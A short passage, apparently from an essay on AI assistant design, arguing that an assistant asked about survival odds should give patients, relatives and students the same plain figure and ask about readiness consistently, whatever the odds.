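If the assistant asks whether she is a patient or a student only when the odds are poor, she can infer the bad news from the question. If it softened the answer for patients, those who want the truth would also have a reason to say they are students.

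The best response is probably to give all three the same figure, plainly, with a sentence on which patients it describes. The rest of the response can then depend on the user's purpose. For example, it can explain how treatment changes the odds for the patient, what help her daughter may need to arrange, or where the student can find the data. A message that reads only "What are the odds?" is harder to answer, because nothing in it shows that the writer is ready for a number. The assistant could reasonably ask how much she wants to know, as long as it asks the same question when the odds are good.
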